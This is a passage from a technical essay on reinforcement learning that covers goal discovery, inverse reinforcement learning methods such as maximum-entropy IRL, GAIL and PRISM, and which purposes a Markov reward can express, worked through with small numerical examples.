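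Training starts from expert demonstrations. At each state the expert visited, the agent proposes alternative actions, tries them and records what follows. Zhang and colleagues use these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the agent first learns to predict the result of each action, such as the error message after an invalid date, and then learns to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the agent compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on both the explanation and the expert's action. For example, if the expert clicked on a $15 blue shirt for a shopper with a $20 budget, the agent might explain that a $30 red one would have exceeded the budget.

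Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks with each of three small language models. With one model, world modelling raised success on a shopping site from 41.8% to 60.2%. With another, self-reflection raised success at travel planning from 17.2% to 32.2%. On a harder set of web tasks, the gains were much smaller and success stayed below 9%. When the researchers added reinforcement learning with rewards on three benchmarks, agents trained with either method still did better than those trained by imitation.

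The agent's own actions made a difference. When a model explained the expert's choices without trying the alternatives, training on those explanations lowered its success rate at shopping from 47.3% to 25.0%. But the purpose still came from the expert. World modelling teaches an agent what follows from a click, but not which click is right. In self-reflection, the model only explains why the expert's choice was better, and that it was better is assumed. Zhang and colleagues noticed a problem with this when they compared many alternatives at once. Some of the alternatives would also have led to success, so the model had to explain what was wrong with a good action.

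### Who chooses the goal

In all of these methods, a person chooses the task, either by commanding a goal or by supplying an expert. Marlos Machado and Michael Bowling tried to let an agent find its own purposes, seven years before Bowling and other colleagues published their analysis of the reward hypothesis. In *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards* (2016), their agent looks for purposes that are "just out of reach" of its current behaviour.

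The agent first acts at random and records how its description of the state changes at each step. A standard method from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, then groups changes that tend to occur together. If an agent happens to leave a building, for example, the light, the temperature and the ground all change at once, and the method can combine these into a single purpose of being outside. Each purpose is a direction of change, e, and the agent learns to pursue it from the reward

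r = e · (φ(s′) − φ(s))

where φ is the list of features that describes a state. It also learns to pursue the opposite change. Each learned policy becomes an option, which stops when the agent can make no further progress. The agent adds the options to its actions and starts again. A change that used to be a rare accident now takes a single decision, which brings other rare changes within reach.

This reverses the usual order, because the purpose is derived from the history and the reward from the purpose. In a test on a ring of 4,096 positions, an agent that moved at random got about 29 positions from its starting point in 1,000 steps. After one round of discovery it got about 169 positions away, and after five rounds about 299, though the distances varied greatly between runs.

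However, the purposes depended on how the designers had described the ring. They wrote each position as a 12-digit binary number, and the agent learned to flip particular digits. Moving from 7 to 8 changes four digits (0111 becomes 1000), so this move stood out from those that changed only one. If the designers had described each position with a single ordinary number, almost every step would have changed it by 1, and the agent would have found just two purposes, going up and going down. Machado and Bowling also found that the number of purposes grew rapidly in larger environments. Their agent had no preference between these purposes because it chose among its options at random.

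Later methods try to choose goals that suit the agent's abilities. Some adjust the difficulty as the agent improves, and others generate intermediate goals on the way to a distant one. Liu and colleagues thought these methods were still hard to extend beyond two-dimensional movement. In their comparison, a method that generated intermediate goals had some success in the spiral maze but rarely if ever completed the robot tasks. More recently, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains agents on goals they set themselves, to prepare them for later tasks, and *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) aims for complex exploration without external rewards.

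Choosing goals for their difficulty or novelty is a good way for an agent to acquire skills, but it gives the agent a reason to abandon each goal once mastered. A corridor agent that chose its goals this way would practise reaching cell 5 until it could do so reliably, then switch to another goal. The agent in the records can already reach cell 5 from anywhere, yet it stays there.

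## How inverse reinforcement learning gets a reward from behaviour

To explain why the corridor agent stays in cell 5, we can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to look for a reward function that would make its recorded behaviour sensible.

Both behaviour-first and reward-first theorists can cite inverse reinforcement learning as support. The data contain no rewards, so a behaviour-first theorist can say that the reward is inferred from behaviour. A reward-first theorist can answer that the result is still a reward, and that it describes the agent's purpose better than the behaviour does. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the latter point, noting that a reward function expresses an agent's preferences succinctly and can be passed on to another agent. But the method can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that some reward explains the agent's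 choices.

### What the method needs

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to find out what natural systems such as animals optimise, and to let machines acquire skills from demonstrations. Economists had already been inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the two fields independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

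The behaviour can be a complete policy or a set of histories. IRL also needs a model of the environment, or at least some experience of it, because a move to the right in cell 4 reveals little unless we know that it leads to cell 5 and that the agent could have gone left.

The last input is an assumption about how the agent chooses. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that nobody can infer a reward from a policy without assuming how the two are related. For example, if the corridor agent were trying to collect as little reward as possible, its records would be evidence that cell 5 carries a penalty. Researchers can also assume the reward and infer something else. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

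### Choosing the reward with the widest margin

Ng and Russell assume that the agent behaves optimally. In every state, the recorded action must then lead to at least as much expected value as any other action a. If the reward depends only on the state, this condition is a set of linear inequalities, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write as

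(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here r lists the reward of each state, P* and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving between states under the recorded action and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹ r lists the state values from the Bellman equation.

In the corridor, the inequalities require only that values never fall from left to right. A reward of 1 in cell 5 satisfies them, but so does a reward of 0 everywhere, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward that maximises the difference in value between the recorded action and the best alternative, summed over all states. They also subtract a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, to favour simple solutions. The rewards have to stay within fixed limits, because otherwise scaling them up could increase the difference indefinitely.

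With γ = 0.9, the total margin in the corridor is

V(5) − V(1) = 3.439r₅ − 0.729r₄ − 0.81r₃ − 0.9r₂ − r₁

Suppose each reward must lie between −1 and 1. If λ = 2, only the reward in cell 5 is worth its penalty, and the method returns the obvious answer of 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. If λ = 0.5, it returns 1 in cell 5 and −1 in every other cell, which describes an agent that also dislikes being anywhere else. If λ = 4, it returns 0 everywhere. The records are the same each time, so the differences come entirely from λ, the weight the theorist gives to simplicity.

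Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid in which one move in ten went in a random direction. Given the complete optimal policy, their program took 1.65 seconds to find a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The two rewards had the same best action in 94% of the squares. Real records are harder to use. If an agent pursues conflicting goals at different times, a reward of 0 everywhere may be the only one that satisfies all the inequalities.

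### Maximum-entropy IRL

A more forgiving approach assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the agent's experience, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The return of a history h is then θ·f(h), where f(h) counts how much of each feature the history contains and θ lists the weights. A policy with the same average counts as an expert's must earn the same expected return, whatever the weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this to guarantee performance close to the expert's, even if its algorithm never recovers the expert's reward. This guarantee helps when the goal is to make a robot drive well, but it doesn't reveal what the expert driver was trying to achieve.

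Many distributions over histories have the same average counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, because it expresses no preference among histories beyond what the counts require. If f̄ is the average count in the records, the problem is to

maximise −Σ P(h) ln P(h), subject to Σ P(h) f(h) = f̄ and Σ P(h) = 1

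The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here θ for the counts and μ for the total probability. Setting the derivative for each P(h) to zero gives −ln P(h) − 1 + θ·f(h) + μ = 0, and therefore

P(h) = exp(θ·f(h)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This form is exact when nothing in the environment is random.

The derivation suits the behaviour-first side well because it never assumes that the agent maximises a reward. The weights θ are multipliers that make the model match the records. They are called a "reward" because, in the resulting model, histories with a higher θ·f(h) are exponentially more probable. However, someone still has to choose the features, and the method cannot recover a purpose that involves none of them.

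To find the weights, one maximises the likelihood of the observed histories. The average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = θ·f̄ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the average count that the model expects, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̄ − Σ P(h) f(h)

or observed counts minus expected counts. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the program raises the weight on motorways, works out the model's new predictions and compares again. It stops when the counts match.

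One can also describe the model one decision at a time. The agent then follows a Boltzmann policy,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and T is a temperature. The agent almost always takes the best action if T is close to 0, and chooses almost at random if T is very high.

### A single choice

Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right, and picks right 9 times in 10. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by the other gives

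ln(0.9/0.1) = (Q(right) − Q(left)) / T

At temperature 1, right is therefore worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than left. At temperature 2, the same choices would imply a difference of 4.4. Adding 5 to both values would not change the choice probabilities. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) treats repeated choices like these, where actions do not change the state, as a special case of IRL.

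The gradient gives the same answer. Let the only feature be 1 for right and 0 for left, so the observed average is 0.9. With a weight of 0, the model's predicted average is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, so the weight should rise. With a weight of 3, the predicted average is 0.953 and the gradient is −0.053, so the weight should fall. The gradient is zero at a weight of 2.2. If the agent had picked right every time, the weight would rise without limit. Strictly consistent behaviour, like the corridor agent's, shows which option the agent prefers but not how strongly.

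The formula does not explain why the agent sometimes goes left, and Rawat and Rust describe several interpretations. In the economists' models, the agent always takes the best option, but an observer cannot see all of its reasons. In other models, the agent makes mistakes or values unpredictability for its own sake. The economists' assumptions about hidden reasons lead to exactly the same choice probabilities as the preference for unpredictability, so the figure of 2.2 is compatible with different accounts of what the agent wants.

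Even two models that both use exponentials can disagree about longer histories. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share the same first turn. An earlier kind of model scores each turn by the best route that follows it, so the two first turns are equally likely and the routes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Ziebart and colleagues give every route a probability of 1/3. In their model, the value of a junction is

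V(s) = T ln Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

At T = 1, a junction with two equally good continuations is worth ln 2 more than one with a single continuation, so the agent is twice as likely to turn towards it. This makes sense if the two routes really are different, but less so if they differ only in which side of a small park they pass.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They represented the roads as over 300,000 segments, fitted 22 features such as road type and turns, and tested the model on 7,403 trips not used to fit it. Its predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, a modest improvement on 72.4% for a model that took the fastest route and 77.7% for the best version of the turn-by-turn model. The models were given each trip's destination, so the test concerned how drivers trade off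 time, turns and road types along the way. Ziebart and colleagues also extended the model to infer destinations from partial routes.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the 2008 model treats some luck as choice, which makes the modelled agent too willing to take risks. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 by counting only the entropy of the agent's actions. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2024 project with Google Maps applied the approach at a much larger scale, fitting a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

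### Imitating without stating a reward

If the aim is only to copy an expert, one can try to do so without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state, without having to work out what the expert wants or how the environment behaves.

Its weakness is that small errors accumulate. A mistake takes the learner to a state that the expert rarely visited, where it has had little training and is more likely to make another mistake. If a clone has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it has a 37% chance of still being on course after 100 steps. Lecture notes from Stanford University describe a partial remedy, which is to let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and add the answers to the training data. But this requires an expert who can answer questions, so it can't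 be done with a finished record alone. A reward can help because it also applies off the expert's path. If every corridor history began in cell 2, a clone that slipped into cell 1 would have no example to follow, but an agent with a map and a reward for cell 5 could work out that it should go right.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) wanted to keep this advantage without first working out a reward. They asked what policy results from running IRL on an expert's behaviour and then reinforcement learning on the resulting reward. They described behaviour by its occupancy ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. For the corridor agent starting in cell 2, with γ = 0.9, the occupancies are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for its three moves and 7.29 for staying in cell 5. The expected return is the sum of each occupancy multiplied by its reward.

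Ho and Ermon use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, the IRL step finds

r̃ = argmaxᵣ {E_expert[r] − max_π (E_π[r] + H(π)) − ψ(r)}

where E[r] is expected return, H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions and ψ is a penalty that restrains the choice of reward. The reinforcement learning step then finds the policy that maximises E_π[r̃] + H(π). Ho and Ermon proved that the two steps together are equivalent to

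minimise d(ρ_π, ρ_expert) − H(π)

where d measures the mismatch between the learner's occupancy and the expert's, in a way that depends on ψ. The reward has disappeared from the problem. If there is no penalty, the learner must match the expert exactly, because IRL could otherwise punish any mismatch with an arbitrarily bad reward. The reward thus acts as a price on differences from the expert, much as θ does in Ziebart and colleagues' derivation.

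Exact matching is unwise with limited data, since the learner could never do anything absent from the records. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that leads to training the learner against a classifier. The classifier estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert, and the learner uses reinforcement learning to maximise the reward −ln D. For an action the learner takes three times as often as the expert, the best classifier gives D = 0.75 and the reward is 0.29, while for one the expert takes three times as often as the learner, D = 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The learner therefore shifts towards actions the expert takes more often than it does.

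This method needs a reward during training, but the final reward doesn't reveal the expert's purpose. Once the learner matches the expert, even the best classifier can't distinguish them, so D = 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every action.

Ho and Ermon tested the adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and it equalled the expert at controlling a humanoid, where cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target. The adversarial method needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had needed in training. Those experts had learned from rewards, so the experiments show that a learner can copy reward-trained behaviour without seeing the reward. How well it would copy behaviour with some other origin remains an open question.

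Later researchers redesigned the classifier so that a usable reward would remain at the end. Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues applied this approach in 2026 to readers of serialised fiction. A reader may pay for the next episode because they enjoy it or because they hope for a good ending, and their expectations of the story are hard to model. Lee and colleagues separated present enjoyment from anticipation by assuming that giving up the story has a payoff of 0.

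GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang and colleagues, also works from recorded transitions without a model of the environment. One neural network estimates the value of each action and another estimates the value of what follows, and the reward is the difference:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

For moving right in cell 4, using the corridor values calculated earlier, this gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which is the correct reward. GLADIUS is proven to converge to the best solution if its networks can represent the true values. Like the fiction study, it needs someone to supply the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust report that a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray makes some of the economists' estimates up to a thousand times faster to compute.

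### Goals that change along the way

A mouse may look for water, drink, and then head home. A fixed reward for places would make both the water and the nest attractive all the time, so it would explain neither journey well. Zhu and colleagues divide a history into stretches and find a reward for each, but a person or another program has to identify where the goal changed. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead lets the weights on features vary over time.

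Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, infer the goals and the moments of switching together. Their method, PRISM, assumes that the agent has a fixed number of reward functions, which they call intentions, and follows a Boltzmann policy for one of them at each step. A small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the history, estimates how likely each intention is. PRISM then combines this estimate with how well each intention explains the action:

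P(intention k) ∝ (network's estimate for k) × π_k(a | s)

Suppose the network gives "water" and "home" equal probability, and the mouse makes a turn that has a probability of 0.8 under "water" and 0.2 under "home". PRISM assigns 80% of that step to "water". It does this for every step, refits each reward to the steps assigned to it, retrains the network and repeats.

Sheng and colleagues first simulated an agent that walked towards a goal but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. After c collisions, its chance of switching intention was 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9. PRISM was not given the collision count, yet its estimates followed the agent's growing tendency to give up and switched sharply after repeated collisions. It also predicted the behaviour slightly better than a method in which switching depends only on the current intention. By Sheng and colleagues' figures,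 PRISM recovered the values more accurately than a single-reward method for giving up (an average error of 5.60, against 6.74), but less accurately for walking to the goal (2.40, against 2.06). The paper nevertheless says that PRISM was the most accurate under both intentions.

They then applied PRISM to records of ten thirsty mice that had explored a labyrinth of 127 nodes in the dark for seven hours. With three intentions, PRISM found one reward that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one with no clear destination, which the researchers called exploration. Switches between these rewards coincided with visits to the water and the entrance. In unseen records, PRISM gave the mice's moves an average log-probability of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method that uses a fixed number of past steps. These values correspond to probabilities of about 52% and 48% for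 the actual move at a typical step.

The agreement with the mice's visits is more convincing than the score. PRISM's network receives the current action before it estimates the intention, so the score may partly reflect access to the action it is supposed to predict. The score also doesn't show how many purposes a mouse has, since it kept improving up to six intentions, the most Sheng and colleagues tried. They chose three because the task had two obvious goals and because three allowed a comparison with earlier work.

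They faced the same choice with videos of human-controlled robot arms, after grouping the images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. Four intentions corresponded to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making minor adjustments. With five or more, the fit improved again, but the stretches became too short to name. Some of the four look more like stages of a task than separate purposes, since a person usually grasps a cup to put it somewhere.

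The mice could get water at most once every 90 seconds, so the same spot was worth visiting at some times and not at others. One could add the time since a mouse's last drink to the state and use a single reward function that depends on both place and time, instead of several reward functions. The mouse would then have one purpose where PRISM finds a switch between two, although its path through the labyrinth would be the same.

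## Can every purpose be written as a reward?

A reward that depends only on location cannot explain why a thirsty mouse leaves the water once it has drunk, but a reward that also depends on thirst can. Whether a reward can express a purpose therefore depends on what information the reward can be based on. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which purposes can be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

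They take a purpose to be a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories. An agent prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, it always prefers the histories that the first policy produces. They proved that a Markov reward can express the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, is new. If all five hold, there is a utility u, a reward r and a discount γ such that

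u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is a single step (an observation and an action), and t · h is the history that starts with t and continues with h. The empty history has utility 0, and the agent prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility.

The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and can vary from step to step. A fixed discount cannot represent some preferences that look rational. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which a three-state model with a fixed discount, fitted to most of an agent's utilities, ranks the two remaining paths in the wrong order.

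The theorem holds in both directions. In a 2026 talk, described by Hadi in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, David Abel stressed that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts all five axioms, whether they mean to or not.

### The four axioms of utility

*Completeness* means that for any two distributions, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies it, but someone who has no view on how justice compares with mercy does not. Slightly improving one option can reveal the difference. Adding a penny to the apple should make the first person choose it, while adding a little more mercy might leave the second person still undecided.

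*Transitivity* rules out cyclic preferences. An agent that preferred cell 5 to cell 3, cell 3 to cell 1, and cell 1 to cell 5 would pay a small fee for each exchange and end up back where it started with less money.

*Independence* concerns mixtures. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same chance of landing heads. Both coins yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields the apple and the other the banana. Independence requires the person to choose the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the coins differ only in what they yield on heads.

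Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, illustrates *continuity* with someone who prefers a holiday in Paris to one in Rome, and Rome to a remote village. Continuity requires that some gamble between Paris and the village be exactly as good to them as a certain trip to Rome. Someone who would refuse any gamble that included the village, however small the chance of ending up there, violates continuity.

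The break-even chance also gives the utility. If a 70% chance of Paris is as good as Rome, then Rome has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where Paris has 1 and the village has 0.

These four axioms already yield a reward of a kind. If h is the history so far and t the next step, one can define the reward for t as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h)

Adding up these changes gives the utility of the whole history. Suppose the purpose in the corridor is to visit cell 1 and then cell 5, with a utility of 1 once the agent has done so and 0 before. The reward for first arriving in cell 5 is 1 if the agent has already been to cell 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent can't work this out from its latest step alone because it has to remember whether it visited cell 1. In general it may have to remember its whole history, which an agent with limited memory can't do.

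### The axiom about time

The fifth axiom makes such memories unnecessary. For any step t and any distributions A and B, the agent must be indifferent between two mixtures:

1/(1 + γ) of t · A and γ/(1 + γ) of B

1/(1 + γ) of t · B and γ/(1 + γ) of A

where γ is short for γ(t). Suppose a good dinner is worth 10, a poor one is worth 4, and an hour's wait beforehand halves the value of either, so γ = 0.5. A two in three chance of the good dinner after a wait, with the poor dinner at once otherwise, is worth ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 4 = 4.67. Swapping the dinners gives ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 10 = 4.67, so the person is indifferent, as the axiom requires.

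The wait reduces the difference between the dinners from 6 to 3, but the poor one is still worse. More generally, a first step can add the same amount to everything that follows and shrink the differences, but it can't reverse the ranking. The mouse breaks this rule if its steps record only places and movements. It would rather drink than go home, but after a drink it would rather go home.

### Two rooms and two lamps

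Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. One task has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it chooses a different action in each state. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and switches on a red or a blue lamp in each. The designer wants the rooms to have different colours but doesn't mind which is which.

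A Markov reward assigns a separate value to each colour in each room. Suppose the two acceptable policies, red then blue and blue then red, each earn a total of 10. Together they use every combination of room and colour once. The two unacceptable policies, which use the same colour in both rooms, also use every combination once, so they must also earn 20 between them. At least one of them therefore earns 10 or more, so no Markov reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

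Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. After a red or blue lamp, the other colour is better. The instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid has the same problem if the state records only the agent's position.

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in how they act in a state that neither ever reaches, and the designer accepts just one of them. No reward can separate them because they always earn the same amount. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case from the start, since the two policies produce identical histories. Excluding it seems right for purposes that concern what happens, but it leaves out a designer's wish for an agent that would act well in situations it never meets.

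These tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to find a suitable reward for each set or show that none existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one.

### Several objectives

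Skalse and Abate drew a blunter conclusion from three other kinds of task in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the full proofs. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

The first kind of task has several objectives. Suppose an assistant serves two people. One policy gives the first person a return of 10 and the second person 0, another does the reverse, and a third gives each of them 4. A designer who wants the worse-off person to do as well as possible prefers the third. If a single reward weights the two people equally, the third policy scores 4 and the others score 5. Shifting weight towards either person raises the score of the policy that favours them and leaves the third at 4. Skalse and Abate proved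 that no other reward on the same states and actions would help, because if any reward gives the right ranking, some weighted sum of the two people's rewards does too.

Limits cause a similar problem. Suppose a courier firm wants as much profit as possible but no more than one accident per thousand days on average. A careful plan earns 5 a day without accidents, and a fast plan earns 8 with two accidents per thousand days, so the firm prefers the careful plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm opens at all. The careful plan then earns 2.5 a day on average, while the fast plan earns 4 with one accident per thousand days, which is within the limit. The firm now prefers the fast plan, and this reversal violates independence.

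Bowling and colleagues conclude that such tasks do not always fit their notion of a goal. A reward-first theorist could reply that the limit is a crude substitute for the cost of an accident. If each accident per thousand days cost the firm 2 a day, the careful plan would score higher in both cases, by 5 to 4 and by 2.5 to 2. This is a good reply if the firm cares about harm, but not if it cares about staying within the limit, for example because the law sets it.

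### Caution

Skalse and Abate's second kind of task involves risk. A policy that always earns 5 has a lower expected return than one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, but a cautious person may prefer the safe policy. Economists represent this caution by applying to the total a function that flattens out, such as the square root. The safe policy then scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the risky one ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66.

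However, the square root of a total is not a sum of separate rewards. Without discounting, earning 5 is worth 2.24 to an agent with nothing but only 1 to an agent that already has 4, since √9 − √4 = 1. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can reproduce these diminishing gains if the discount is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all histories the same way, one return is just the other rescaled and shifted.

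This kind of caution violates only the fifth axiom, so adding the total so far to the state solves the problem. Other kinds are harder to accommodate. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between another 0 and another 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom here too, and add the first reward to the state. This change reproduces the best policy, but not the whole ranking. Suppose the agent's score is its expected total minus three times the variance. A certain 1 then scores 1 and a certain 0 scores 0, but an even chance of either scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. The agent therefore prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, even though it prefers 1 to 0. This violates independence however much the agent remembers.

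People also often violate independence, but Bowling and colleagues don't consider this a refutation, because what people want is distinct from how they behave when they pursue it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends being open to other ways of describing goals, since some purposes the axioms exclude may be worth having.

### What an agent could have done

The third kind of task, which Skalse and Abate call a modal task, depends on what is possible for the agent. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". Suppose an agent walks from cell 1 of the corridor to cell 5. It has obeyed the instruction if the corridor is open, but not if a door between cells 4 and 5 has locked behind it, even though it may have taken the same steps in both cases.

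For any one environment, a designer can write a suitable reward by working out which states the agent can return from. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward works in every environment if the task really depends on what is possible. They consider this a serious limitation because the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments the designer does not fully know. Modal instructions, which depend on what is possible, are also useful in practice. An agent trained in an imperfect simulation may be safer if it avoids states from which an accident is possible, as well as accidents themselves.

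Empowerment is also a modal objective, because it measures how many outcomes the agent could bring about. In the open corridor, the agent could receive a reward of 1.58 in cell 3, equal to that cell's empowerment over one step. With a wall between cells 3 and 4, the agent could reach only two cells from cell 3, so the right reward would be 1. An agent could calculate the reward from a learned model of its surroundings, but the reward would then depend on everything that had shaped the model. According to Hadi, Ringstrom argued at Abel's talk that empowerment can explain why an agent prefers some outcomes to others, which would make preferences secondary.

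### A richer state or more rewards

The reward-first reply to the rooms example is to let the agent remember the last colour and reward it for choosing the other one. Abel and Ho point to newer work in which the agent keeps track of the reward it has gathered so far, so it can aim to keep the total within a range.

Adding to the state is often right in practice, but it weakens the hypothesis. If the state contains the whole history, every ranking that satisfies the first four axioms has a reward that depends only on the latest state, so the fifth axiom excludes nothing. Such a state also helps a learner little, because the learner never encounters the same history twice. The reply is informative only if a small addition to the state is enough, as it is for the rooms and the mouse.

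Another reply is to use several rewards without combining them. Abel compared these to the red, green and blue channels of an image. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that vectors of rewards can express more than single rewards, but only by violating at least one axiom. Reinforcement learning can still be used with several rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that algorithms already exist for some tasks of all three kinds. But using several rewards means giving up the reward hypothesis, which concerns a single number.

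At Abel's talk, the neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended the idea that a single number can represent value. He argued that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as a walk on the beach and an apple. Apparent violations of the axioms might come from shortcuts that the brain takes because its capacity is limited. Others at the talk mentioned the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of Gauguin, whose obligations to his family and drive to paint do not fit on one scale. A common currency would explain how Gauguin reaches a decision, but it would not show that he had a complete ranking beforehand, since a person can choose between two things without judging either to be at least as good as the other.

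### Reward-free purposes in reward notation

Several of the accounts that do without reward are easy to translate into it. In active inference, the risk of a plan is the divergence between its predicted outcomes Q and the preferred outcomes P. This splits into two parts:

D(Q‖P) = −E_Q[ln P(o)] − H(Q)

If each outcome o earns a reward of ln P(o), the first part is the negative of the expected reward. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) state the general rule in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Expected return weights each reward by d(s, a), which is how often the policy is in state s and takes action a, so any objective that is a fixed weighted sum of these frequencies can be written as a reward.

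Reaching a goal is also easy to express as a reward: the agent receives 1 when it first enters the goal cell and 0 otherwise, and the discount determines how much speed matters. Even Ringstrom and Schrater's planning formula, which Ringstrom offers as an alternative to value functions, is a Bellman equation. Its reward is the chance of succeeding at this step without breaking a constraint, and its discount is the chance of continuing safely. This discount varies from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow. The rest of the method tracks when and where the agent finishes, which is more information than the formula's single number contains.

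Telic states can express goals that rewards cannot. For example, an agent with the earlier two-rank goal cares only whether at least 90% of histories end in cell 5, so it prefers a 90% success rate to an 80% one. If a fair coin toss sends it to cell 1 half the time, the rates fall to 45% and 40%. Both are below 90%, so the agent is indifferent between them. This violates the independence axiom, so no reward can express the goal.

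### Entropy

The second part of the risk, the entropy H(Q), is not a reward. An agent that maximises the entropy of its location gives a score of 0 to a policy that always stays in cell 1, 0 to one that always stays in cell 5, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to an even mixture of the two. It is therefore indifferent between the two pure policies but prefers the mixture. This violates independence, because if the pure policies are equally good, mixing them should be as good as mixing cell 5 with itself, which is just cell 5.

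Zahavy and colleagues also argue that for any Markov reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, whereas maximising entropy may require a random policy. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) applies this result to inverse reinforcement learning, where it means that the demonstrator may be pursuing an objective that no Markov reward matches.

The difference affects behaviour. With the earlier target of 90% for cell 5 and 2.5% for each other cell, matching the target gives an expected log-preference of −0.46, while always ending in cell 5 gives −0.11, so an agent that maximises the reward always goes to cell 5. An agent that minimises the whole risk matches the target, because matching has an entropy of 0.46, which more than offsets its lower reward.

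Wanting variety within a history is different from wanting a random mixture of histories. A traveller who likes to alternate between the mountains and the sea has an ordinary preference about histories, which a reward that depends on the last holiday can express. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it but still prefer to toss a coin. A reward-first theorist can include the toss in the history and reward fairness. This works if the parent values a fair procedure, but if an agent values entropy itself, the history contains no such event to reward.

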